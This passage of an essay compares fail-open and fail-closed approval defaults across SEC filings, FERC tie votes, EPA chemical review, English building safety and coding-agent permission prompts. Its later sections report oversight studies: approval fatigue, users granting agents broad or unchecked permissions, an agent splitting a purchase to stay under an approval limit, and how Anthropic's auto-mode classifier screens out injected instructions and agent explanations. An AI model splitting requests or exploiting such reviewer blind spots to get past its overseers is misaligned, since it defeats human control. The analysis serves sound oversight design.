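| Traditional IPO | 30 |
| IPO of a SPAC, a shell that raises money to buy a business later | 20 |
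| New shares from a company already on the market | 10 |
| Direct listing | 2 |
| Other | 19 |

Wang and colleagues found only 23 filings without the delaying amendment during the 34-day shutdown of 2018–19, and knew of none that took effect. Ervine recalls that most companies put the amendment back once the SEC reopened.

Many of the companies that went ahead in 2025 had already been through part of the review. Of the 132 filings, 96 amended an existing statement, and most of the IPOs had made significant progress with the SEC before the shutdown. Ervine inferred from MapLight's earlier filing dates that the company probably had few or no staff comments left to answer. Similarly, if the engineer at an approval gate had checked a deletion plan during the day and fallen asleep before the final request, her earlier check would still have lowered the chance of harm.

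The shutdown had stopped the SEC's review, but a company that wanted a Nasdaq listing still had to satisfy the exchange. According to LexBlog, Nasdaq said it would list a company whose filing the SEC hadn't declared effective, provided the company had cleared the SEC's comments.

When the SEC reopened, it had more than 900 registration statements that had arrived during the shutdown. Its guidance of 13 November, which Morrison (2025) reproduces in *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*, let filings on the 20-day route continue and queued the rest in order of arrival. Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of share-sale filings kept the delaying amendment, but subtracting 132 from 900 doesn't give the number that waited, because the two counts cover different sets of filings.

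A company that dropped its delaying amendment on 12 November could sell shares from about 2 December, however long the review backlog was, while one that had waited for review since early October had no such date. That gives companies a reason to let their filings take effect automatically sooner in the next shutdown, even if review would have improved them.

### Liability in place of review

In its November guidance, the SEC reminded companies that they remain liable for what they file, whether or not anyone at the SEC has read it. If a registration statement contains a serious misstatement, investors can sue the company, generally without proving that it meant to mislead them. MapLight warned in its prospectus that relying on the 20-day rule might lead to lawsuits, an order halting use of the filing, and a sharp fall in the share price. Nobody seems to have compared how investors fared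 in these offerings with how they fared in reviewed ones, and misstatements can take years to be discovered.

Liability gives a company a reason to check its own filing while the regulator is away, but only if the damages are large enough. Suppose a company could raise an extra $50 million by hiding a failed drug trial, and there is a 60% chance that investors would find out and win damages. If the damages were also $50 million, the company would expect to pay $30 million and keep $20 million. Damages would have to reach about $83 million to remove the expected profit. A young company that had already spent the money couldn't pay either amount, so it helps that directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too.

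The SEC has also made it easier for companies to limit such lawsuits. In September 2025 it announced that a clause forcing investors into arbitration wouldn't affect its decision on when a filing takes effect. The SEC accepted that one-to-one arbitration may give some investors less financial reason to bring a claim. Its May 2026 proposal would let more companies use filings that take effect automatically, raising the share of reporting companies that are eligible from 37% to 74%, according to SRFC. Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Transformative Offering Reform* points out that staff could then review fewer filings before the sale. Preventing harm would therefore depend more on liability, while some investors may have less reason to sue.

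Liability for an AI agent's actions matters most when the agent harms people outside the company using it. In the 2 a.m. example, the company would lose its own data if the agent deleted the wrong table, so it already has a reason to be careful, and a fine would add little. If the table held customers' medical records, the company might risk the deletion to save itself some work unless it had to compensate the customers.

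The SEC can also act after a filing takes effect. It can suspend the registration statement with a stop order, and Wang and colleagues warn that staff may still send comments and ask for amendments. These steps protect future buyers better than people who already own the shares. Trading often starts as soon as a filing takes effect, and a sudden halt would leave recent buyers uncertain about what they owned. The SEC recognized this difficulty two weeks before the shutdown, when it changed a rule under which a challenge to the staff's decision automatically put that decision on hold.

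Under a newer SEC rule, trading platforms have been able since 17 September 2026 to offer digital tokens representing a company's shares, even if the company had no part in creating them. The platform must notify the company, which has 30 days to object. If the company doesn't object, there is currently no process for removing the tokens, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A Time-Sensitive Update on New SEC Tokenization Rule* (2026). The Chamber advises companies to make sure letters to their head office reach the legal department in time. A company could therefore permanently lose its veto because a letter was misrouted, which seems a poor reason to lose it. Letting companies object later, with notice to traders, would be safer.

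### A tie over New England's electricity prices

Electric utilities set their own wholesale rates but must give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) 60 days' notice of a change. The new rate then takes effect unless FERC orders otherwise. FERC can suspend a rate for up to five months while it holds a hearing, but it needs a majority vote to act. If one of its five seats is empty, the commissioners can split two to two, and the rate takes effect even though half of them opposed it.

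This happened after ISO New England, the region's grid operator, held an auction on 3 February 2014 to buy capacity, which is a promise to be able to supply electricity three years later. There was too little competition, so the operator's own pricing rules set some of the prices. The region's yearly capacity cost rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. The appeals court's opinion, *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Brown, 2016), describes what followed.

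ISO New England filed the auction results on 28 February. The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut objected in April, arguing that a supplier had used its market power to raise the price. FERC asked ISO New England for more information in June and got it on 17 July. Sixty-one days later, FERC's secretary announced that the rates had taken effect by operation of law. Two commissioners had wanted to examine whether the rates were reasonable. The other two would have approved them. One of those two, who later became chair, believed that FERC had no authority to examine the rates if the auction had followed its approved rules.

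A tied vote is different from an absent reviewer because the commissioners have read the filing and two of them object to it. Suppose that 5% of filings are harmful, and that each of four reviewers independently objects to 80% of harmful filings and 10% of harmless ones. The vote splits two–two on about 15% of the harmful filings and 5% of the harmless ones, so a filing with a split vote has about a 14% chance of being harmful, up from 5%. Real commissioners discuss cases and may share political views, so their votes are less informative than this example assumes. Even so, a gate with several reviewers shouldn't treat a tie as if nobody had answered. It could pass the request to another reviewer or refuse it.

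### Appealing a decision that nobody made

Public Citizen and Connecticut asked FERC to reconsider. FERC's secretary replied that there was no order to reconsider, so the two took their case to the D.C. Circuit, which dismissed it in October 2016. The court held that a tie was not an action of the commission and that the secretary's notice only described the law's effect. It also held that FERC had not failed in a duty, because the statute allowed it to hold a hearing but didn't require one.

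The D.C. Circuit (2007) had reached the same result when the telecommunications regulator tied in a vote on a petition that the law treated as granted after a deadline. The court admitted that "we lack jurisdiction in what may be the hardest cases", and Brown later repeated the point. The commission would have had to defend its reasons in court if it had unanimously approved the New England rates, but it did not have to because its members were divided.

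The objectors could still file a complaint against the rates under another section of the same law, but they would then have to prove that the rates were unlawful. In the first procedure, the other side had the burden of proof. The objectors also feared that their complaint would face a stricter legal test. Consumers would pay the higher charges in the meantime.

Brown wrote that any unfairness was for Congress to fix, and in 2018 Congress did so. If a rate takes effect because FERC is tied or has too few members to vote, the law now treats its failure to act as an order accepting the rate, so that people can appeal. Each commissioner must also put a written explanation on the record. In 2014 the commissioners had chosen to publish statements, but the court couldn't treat those statements as FERC's reasons. The law doesn't cover a commission that has enough members but misses the deadline.

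The first court to apply the new law reviewed a rule change by PJM, which runs the grid for about 50 million people. The change took effect in 2021 after FERC's commissioners tied, leaving two opposing sets of reasons. Power producers argued that a tied commission has no reasoning of its own, so a court must always find the result arbitrary. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023), Judge Roth rejected this argument because it would let anyone defeat a rate that took effect after a tie just by appealing. The court examined whether the commissioners who accepted the rate had given sound reasons based on the evidence, and upheld the change. Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023) called the approach very reasonable. However, it allows two commissioners' reasons to support a rule that never won a majority.

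When a filing takes effect because the regulator did not act, the effective date can be unclear. Another tied vote at FERC in 2021 let utilities in the Southeast set up a platform for trading electricity. FERC had twice asked them for more information, and each reply restarted the 60 days. The last period ended on a Sunday, and the Monday was a holiday. FERC's notice said that the plan took effect on Tuesday 12 October, and opponents asked for a rehearing on 12 November. FERC rejected their requests as two days late because it dated its failure to act to the Monday. In July 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that FERC could have acted until the Tuesday and that, allowing for another holiday in November, the requests were on time (Wilkins and Rao, 2023, *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. FERC*). The court sent the case back to FERC. It had taken the opponents 20 months to establish that they could object,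 and the platform had started running in the meantime.

A fail-open approval gate can cause the same problem if its log records only "approved". A sleeping engineer can't give reasons as the commissioners did, so the log should record the timeout and name the person who chose the rule that let the action through. If a customer later complains about a deletion, the company can ask that person to justify the rule, and the engineer would only have to explain why she didn't answer.

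## New chemicals and tall buildings, where silence means no

In June 2016 the United States switched its approval system for new chemicals from fail-open to fail-closed. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical sent EPA a notice and could start production 90 days later, unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Since the 2016 amendments, the company has had to wait until EPA makes a finding about the risk. EPA still has a 90-day limit, but if it misses the limit, the company has to keep waiting, even for years.

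### What silence meant under the old rule

According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, about 20% of notices got a formal finding before 2016. EPA "dropped" the other 80% from review, and the companies were free to begin. Freedhoff (2026), who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told the Senate that EPA had taken a quick look at some of these chemicals and felt confident they were safe. For others, it knew too little to be sure, and the 90 days ran out. *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff* gives no figures for the two groups.

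An official with no concerns could approve a chemical with little effort by staying silent, because only restrictions and refusals needed a written decision. After the reversal, EPA also had to write a finding for every harmless chemical, which it estimates increased its workload about fivefold. Freedhoff recalls EPA advising Congress that the changes would only codify what it already did, and says that some staff were shocked when they read the final law.

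The same thing would happen to an engineer who objects to one agent request in five and lets the rest be approved by default. If her company made the gate fail-closed, she would have to answer all five, and the harmless requests would start to queue.

The table compares the two periods, using EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* for the old rule and EPA's later statistics for the new one. The fees come from the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023) and the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026). Years run from October to September. An ordinary notice is one for a new chemical rather than a microbe or a new use.

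| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that ended in restrictions, a ban or withdrawal | 13% (1979 to June 2016) | 66% (June 2016 to March 2025) |
| Ordinary notices received | 589 (2015) | 167 (2024) |
| New chemicals entering production | About 380 a year (2010–15) | About 110 a year (2022–24) |
| Standard fee for an ordinary notice | $2,500 | $16,000 from 2018, $37,000 from 2024 |

The rise in restrictions began before the reversal, while EPA's silence still counted as approval. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* put the share of notices that had led to restrictions, extra testing or withdrawal at about 10% by September 2004. Subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones gives about 24% for the years from then until June 2016.

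The share has also varied widely under the new rule. Of the chemicals it made findings on, EPA cleared 22% without restrictions in 2017, 77% in 2019 and 19% in 2023. The 2019 jump may partly reflect a change in the legal form of restrictions, because EPA counts a chemical as unrestricted even if a separate rule limits new uses of it. Richard Engler, a chemist who spoke for an industry coalition, estimated that EPA restricts 85% to 90% of new chemicals when those rules are included. His estimate appears in the transcript of a Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works hearing, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026).

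EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. In almost nine years, it issued orders keeping only 23 chemicals off the market, either permanently or until it had more information, and an appeals court overturned nine of those orders. Most companies that wait long enough get permission, usually with conditions.

### How late the answers are

*EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) examined the delays and grouped finished reviews by how long they had taken. The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

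| Year EPA finished the review | Ordinary notices, within 90 days | Ordinary notices, over 180 days | Microbe notices, within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 97% |
| January to May 2022 | 0% | 90% | 65% |

In every period, more than half of the ordinary reviews took over 180 days, which is twice the legal limit. These figures leave out reviews that EPA hadn't finished. In May 2022 it was still working on 10% of the ordinary notices it had received in 2018.

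The last column covers microbes for commercial use, such as yeast that makes biofuel. Their reviews have the same 90-day limit and the same fail-closed default, yet EPA finished most of them on time, so the default alone can't explain the long delays for chemicals. Microbes may be easier to judge. EPA received only 8 to 32 notices for microbes a year and nearly always cleared them without restrictions. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that EPA also regularly meets the companies before they file. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 14 had not asked for such a meeting.

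GAO found that EPA usually finished fewer than one in ten of its chemical reviews within 90 days, but EPA disputes that it missed the deadlines. Its regulations let a company suspend the 90-day period by giving notice, and officials told GAO that companies had done so in almost all the late cases. EPA searched its records from June 2016 to July 2022 for late findings without a suspension and found 22, which it attributed to data entry errors. Twenty were late by a week or less.

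The law also lets EPA extend a review by up to 90 days for good cause, but EPA must publish its reasons, and a court can review them. By early 2023 EPA had used this power once, because of a government shutdown. An agreed suspension needs no public explanation, and because it stops the deadline from passing, EPA keeps the fee it would otherwise have to refund.

The reversal also weakened the companies' bargaining position. Before 2016, a company that refused to suspend the review could start production on day 91 unless EPA acted first. Now a company that refuses gains little, because it still can't start production, and its refusal may lead EPA to restrict the chemical before the agency has finished studying it. The English builders who agreed to late extensions of planning deadlines had a similar reason.

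### Why the backlog has lasted ten years

When the law changed, EPA had 334 submissions under review and restarted them all under the new standard. By January 2017 it had about 600, according to *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, a law firm's note. EPA then cut the backlog to about 150 and credited more efficient methods, such as reviewing similar chemicals together. The law firm pointed out that only 10% of the new chemicals reviewed since the law changed had received neither an order nor a rule on new uses. A hurried reviewer at a fail-closed gate can attach conditions to an approval instead of working out whether the applicant needs them.

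The backlog later returned. On 1 April 2025 EPA had 427 notices pending, about two years' work at the previous fiscal year's rate of 216 completed. For 136 of the 427, EPA was waiting for companies to send information or sign an order. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), an industry tracker, counted 453 chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year.

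Including exemption applications, mostly for chemicals made in small amounts, the queue totaled 564 in April 2025. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) gives 584 for January 2026 and 571 for 1 June, and predicts that the delays will continue for the rest of the year. The queue has hardly changed even though companies file far fewer notices than ten years ago.

EPA mainly blames a shortage of staff. The office that administers the law had about 300 full-time staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, when it thought it needed 374. In June 2022 its new chemicals division had two human health assessors. EPA received 513 notices and exemption applications that fiscal year, or more than 250 per assessor, although contractors drafted parts of the assessments. EPA planned to expand to about 11 assessors, but new ones need long training from the senior staff who would otherwise be reviewing chemicals.

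Higher spending hasn't cleared the queue. EPA's spending on chemical reviews averaged $59.7 million a year from 2016 to 2022 and reached $96.4 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the 2016 law also required EPA to evaluate chemicals already on the market, and a reorganization in 2020 moved about 15% of the new-chemicals staff to that work. EPA had expected $20 million a year from company fees but collected $2.7 million to $5.5 million in most years. The office has lost about 40 of the roughly 360 people it had at the end of the Biden administration, Freedhoff said.

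EPA also has to redo many assessments, often because companies send new information after a review has begun. In the six months to March 2025, 80 of the 258 assessments it completed were rework. An environmental group told GAO that companies could shorten the delays by sending complete information at the start. Engler disagreed that missing data was the main cause and blamed vague terms in the law that lead EPA to study unlikely uses.

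The 2016 law changed the default, the number of findings and the duties for older chemicals all at once, so comparing totals can't isolate the effect of the default. The new default most directly changes who is affected by a shortage of reviewers. An overloaded EPA would have let more chemicals through unexamined under the old rule, exposing workers and the public to any risks, whereas now the companies have to wait.

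### Lost innovation or missed hazards

Companies say that the wait drives new products away. In GAO's 2025 report, 16 of the 19 manufacturers reported delays. When GAO asked how the review process had affected them, 11 said it had damaged relations with customers, 10 mentioned a financial effect and 6 said it gave existing chemicals an advantage. One had withdrawn a bid to supply the government because it risked penalties if EPA answered too late. GAO didn't check these accounts independently, and the companies had an interest in complaining. But GAO chose them from among companies that had filed notices, so it would have missed any that had given up on the American market.

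The number of chemicals entering production is better evidence. It fell by about 70%, from 380 a year to 110, so companies weren't just dropping speculative filings. Higher fees probably caused some of this decline. Ordinary notices fell from 589 in 2015 to 371 in 2018, then to 178 in 2019, the first year of the $16,000 fee. The American Chemistry Council attributed the earlier fall to the new law and uncertainty about review times in its 2026 tracker, and linked the later one to the fee on its 2023 page. Both explanations may be right. A company might also make a chemical abroad or use an existing one, so the figures don't measure the total loss of innovation.

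The environmental group interviewed for GAO's 2023 report objected to judging EPA by its speed, because the law is meant to ensure a thorough check before a chemical reaches the market. Freedhoff argued that the new rule, had it applied from the start, might have prevented some contaminated industrial sites, polluted drinking water and lead poisoning. These examples are weak because a stricter default for new chemicals would not have stopped chemicals already in use. Industry was using lead long before 1976, and as Freedhoff noted, most chemicals on EPA's list were already in use that year and were added without review. Her account of chemicals that EPA knew too little about when time ran out is a better argument for the new rule, but without a count of those that later caused harm, nobody can weigh the rule's benefits against the lost production.

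Delay can also keep more dangerous chemicals in use. EPA finished nine of its first ten evaluations of existing chemicals late, and these chemicals stayed on sale in the meantime. While the agency is silent about a new solvent, companies can't sell it but can keep using the old one, even if the new one is safer.

Delay can make a worthwhile review harmful. Suppose an old solvent does $2 million of harm a year. A replacement has a 10% chance of doing $5 million a year and otherwise does none, and a review would reveal which. Approving the replacement at once means an expected $500,000 of harm a year. Reviewing it first means $2 million a year until the review ends, and then an average of $200,000, because there is a 10% chance that users keep the old solvent. Each year of review therefore adds $1.5 million of expected harm, and each year afterwards prevents $300,000. It takes about 15 months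 after a 90-day review to make up for the harm added by waiting, and ten years after a two-year review.

This also applies to an agent that asks permission to install a security update. Refusing by default leaves the known flaw in place, so *D* in the earlier formula should include the chance of an attack as well as the harm from the delay.

### What Congress has proposed

EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to reconsider the rule. Committees in both chambers published drafts.

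The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would keep the fail-closed default. If EPA missed a deadline, the agency's head would have to explain why in writing, without delegating. The draft would also limit a company's suspension to 180 days. Written explanations would make delays harder to hide, but with more than 400 notices overdue, they could easily become form letters.

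The Senate draft is less clear. It would set different time limits for different kinds of chemicals, but the numbers are still blank. It would also stop EPA from using its own delays as a reason to request an extension. Freedhoff couldn't tell whether a chemical could go on sale if the time ran out, and warned that allowing that would bring back the old system. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* found only one way this could happen, a "stewardship pathway" for chemicals with specific uses and binding conditions. The law firm isn't neutral, since Engler is its director of chemistry.

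Senator Alex Padilla opposed approving unreviewed chemicals just because "a critically understaffed EPA" had missed a deadline, but thought a firmer deadline might be worth discussing if the agency were fully staffed. Making the default depend on the number of reviewers is sensible in principle. It would also give opponents of regulation less reason to cut EPA's staff, since cuts would no longer lead to automatic approvals.

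Both drafts would also change the standard of proof. EPA can currently restrict a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk. The drafts would generally require it to find that the risk is more likely than not. Padilla objected that EPA then couldn't act on a 45% chance that a chemical causes cancer in pregnant women. Engler replied that EPA now demands something like 99% confidence that a chemical is safe before clearing it without restrictions.

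The earlier formula favors neither standard in every case. Proceeding and refusing cost the same on average when

p = D / (L + D).

If allowing a harmful chemical would do nine times as much damage as restricting a safe one, EPA should restrict a chemical once the chance that it is harmful exceeds 10%. A 50% threshold is right only if the two mistakes would do equal damage. That threshold would also weaken the fail-closed rule, because EPA would still have to answer but would often have to approve a chemical when it had little information.

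By early summer neither draft had become a bill. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* noted that one other proposal, the Sound Science Act, had been introduced, and that renewing the fees in some form had broad support.

### Tall buildings in England

England adopted a fail-closed rule for tall residential buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. Since October 2023, developers have needed approval from the Building Safety Regulator before starting a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building, but at the end of 2025 the median time for its older new-build cases was 37 weeks.

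A developer that has borrowed £50 million at 8% a year would pay about £1.9 million in interest over the extra 25 weeks of waiting. That is a large sum, but a serious structural fault or fire risk can cost far more to fix once people live in the building, so a fail-closed default is easier to justify here than for most planning decisions.

The regulator has blamed poor applications for the delays, while developers have complained of unclear guidance and too few specialists. Clearing old cases can also make current service look worse than it is, because their long waits can raise the median waiting time even while new applicants are getting faster answers. Publishing waiting times by the month applications were received would avoid this, provided the figures included applications still awaiting a decision.

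If the regulator misses its deadline and the developer hasn't agreed to an extension, the developer can ask the housing secretary to decide. The weakness of this escalation, which the Dutch housing minister saw in a similar plan, is that the second decision-maker needs the same scarce expertise as the first. The government has instead concentrated on the regulator. A central team now handles new buildings, and in January 2026 the regulator left the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, to become a separate body.

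Some developers have turned to other types of building, including lower blocks that don't need the regulator's approval. This bypass is legal, but a block just under 18 metres may be nearly as dangerous in a fire as one just over it, and the city gets fewer homes on the same land. Any gate with a fixed threshold encourages this kind of bypass. In *SARC*'s example, purchases of €50,000 or more need approval, so an agent could avoid it by splitting a €60,000 order in two. The gate should add up related orders before it applies the limit.

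## Coding-agent permission prompts, approved by habit or switched off

Someone using a coding agent can switch off its permission prompts by changing a setting, or can click "yes" without reading them, whereas an English property developer can avoid the Building Safety Regulator only by designing a different building.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *permission modes*, the agent can read project files freely but must stop for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a command or use the network. The user can approve the action once or allow that kind of action from then on, and it doesn't run until she answers. An agent that edits a file, runs a test and edits the file again may stop three times in a minute. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats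 the point of being faster.

Permission prompts are annoying because there are so many of them and because the agent stops working until the user answers. A fail-open gate could ask just as often, but the agent would keep working if the user ignored it. So only the waiting is due to the fail-closed default, and the evidence on coding agents rarely separates the effect of waiting from the effect of the number of prompts.

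### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which is unlikely to approve requests out of boredom, approves about 99% of those it gets, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

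The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are willing to say no. But rejecting a plan usually means asking for a better one, while rejecting a command interrupts work the user has already asked for. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly. The developers put a lot of effort into plans, because changing a design is easier than changing finished code, and rarely watched the agent while it worked. Many also assumed that the agent would do what its plan said. A developer who has just argued over a plan may see the prompts that follow as questions she has already answered.

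Prompts are also harder to judge than plans. Most prompts show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains, so a user could read it carefully and still not know whether to approve it.

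Salerno and colleagues also surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

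### The planted command

Anthropic also tested reviewers directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a custom-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

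| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. Giving them the final decision on blocked commands would have been much worse, since they approved 800 of the 937 commands that the automated reviewer had blocked. They might have been more careful if they had seen in the prompt that another reviewer had just blocked the command.

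With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and some interviewees paid less attention in a controlled environment. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The result is a poor estimate of how an engineer would treat a command aimed at her company's live database, but it shows that a prompt alone doesn't make people check.

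The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, compared with about 17% early on. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing many of them. Some of the drop may instead occur because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

If fatigue is the problem, showing people fewer prompts should help. Yan (2026) compared three designs in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

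| Design | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| An automated reviewer allows some actions and passes the rest to the user | 10 | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people noticeably more careful, even though the automated reviewer forwarded all seven unrequested actions to them. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. These participants caught a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they saw plain descriptions instead of commands, but the two tasks are too different to be sure. Some of Yan's unrequested actions were also ones a reasonable person might welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

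The users who set their own rules did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about the unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them, so putting off the decision until the prompt appeared didn't lead them to make it carefully. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups isn't fully randomized.

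### Switching the prompts off

Anthropic has published three figures on how often Claude Code users avoid prompts altogether. Each includes some behavior that is perfectly sensible.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Work on an isolated machine where mistakes do little damage |
| Users who have ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | A single click to allow a harmless test |
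| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% | Narrow rules for particular commands |

Many of the rules are broad. Anthropic found that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which is practically the same. If these are shares of all active users, as the total suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

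The security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. Of these, 22.2% allowed the agent to delete files without asking, 14.5% allowed it to run any Python script, and 14.4% allowed it to run any Node.js script. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything.

UpGuard's figures for broad rules are lower than Anthropic's. The rules for Python, Node.js and direct shell access would together cover at most 31.5% of files, and only if no file had more than one of them. But UpGuard counted files for single projects, while Anthropic counted people, who may have many projects. UpGuard also published in January, five months before Anthropic's count. Developers don't usually publish these files, so those who did may be less careful than most.

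Claude Code encourages some of the broad rules. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude offers to stop asking about them. The rule has to cover small variations, so someone who has approved downloads from several web pages may be offered a rule that allows downloads from anywhere. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue rather than a real preference, in which case the rule turns a few tired approvals into a permanent permission.

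OpenAI has seen the same habits in Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox that restricts what it can change and blocks internet access, and it asks before doing anything outside. According to Trębacz and colleagues, users respond by switching to full access, writing rules that are too broad, or approving commands they don't understand. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and one settings file gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off. OpenAI doesn't give rates for most of this, and like Anthropic, it was introducing a product to replace the prompts. But its account suggests that asking less often isn't enough, because in its illustration of internal use, only 720 of every 10,000 actions left the sandbox and would have needed approval.

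These figures don't measure how much bypassing the fail-closed default causes. No comparison group had prompts that were approved automatically after a few minutes, and the 60-second timer that Claude Code briefly had in July applied only to questions. Some users would have bypassed any gate with such frequent prompts. Still, the default wouldn't have to cause most of the bypassing to lose its advantage. If users answer 99% of prompts and catch 13.6% of harmful actions, the earlier formula shows that the default loses its advantage once it causes more than an extra 6.9% of all requests to bypass review. If bypassed sessions contain a quarter of all requests, the default would reach that limit by causing a little over a quarter of the bypassing.

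A company could test the effect of approving commands by default by randomly giving some users prompts that wait for an answer and others prompts that count silence as approval after a time limit. Both groups should see the same number of prompts. The company would have to run the test in a sandbox, since dangerous commands would sometimes be approved in the second group while users were away.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them (28%), the user had turned on automatic approval for everything. This doesn't show that automatic approval is riskier, because about the same share of Claude Code sessions start with the checks bypassed. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many sessions of each kind ended without an incident.

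### Whether auto mode reduced harm

Anthropic's answer to these habits is auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated reviewer called the classifier. To see whether this reduced harm in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model scored how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

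This comparison leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. Suppose people run equal numbers of sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions but 3,000 auto sessions. The rates would then imply serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions. Auto mode would have the lower rate among flagged sessions but slightly more harm overall. Anthropic's figures don't rule this out, because they don't include how often each kind of session was flagged.

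The two groups probably did different work as well. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and some people who use it go back to manual review for their riskiest tasks. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when a session involves live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends this. Manual sessions may therefore have had more opportunities for serious harm.

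Auto sessions run longer without interruption, so each one may contain more actions that could go wrong. If so, the lower rate per session understates auto mode's safety advantage. But the grading model could have missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the tester study, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands.

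### How the automated reviewer decides

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most files in its project folder without review, because the user can usually undo those edits. The user's narrow rules, such as permission to run a particular test, still apply, but Claude Code suspends very broad ones until the user leaves auto mode. This may explain some of auto mode's advantage, since under manual approval those broad rules let risky commands run without review.

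Most other actions go to the classifier. Its input includes the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and instructions hidden on a web page don't reach the classifier directly. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that job or invented it.

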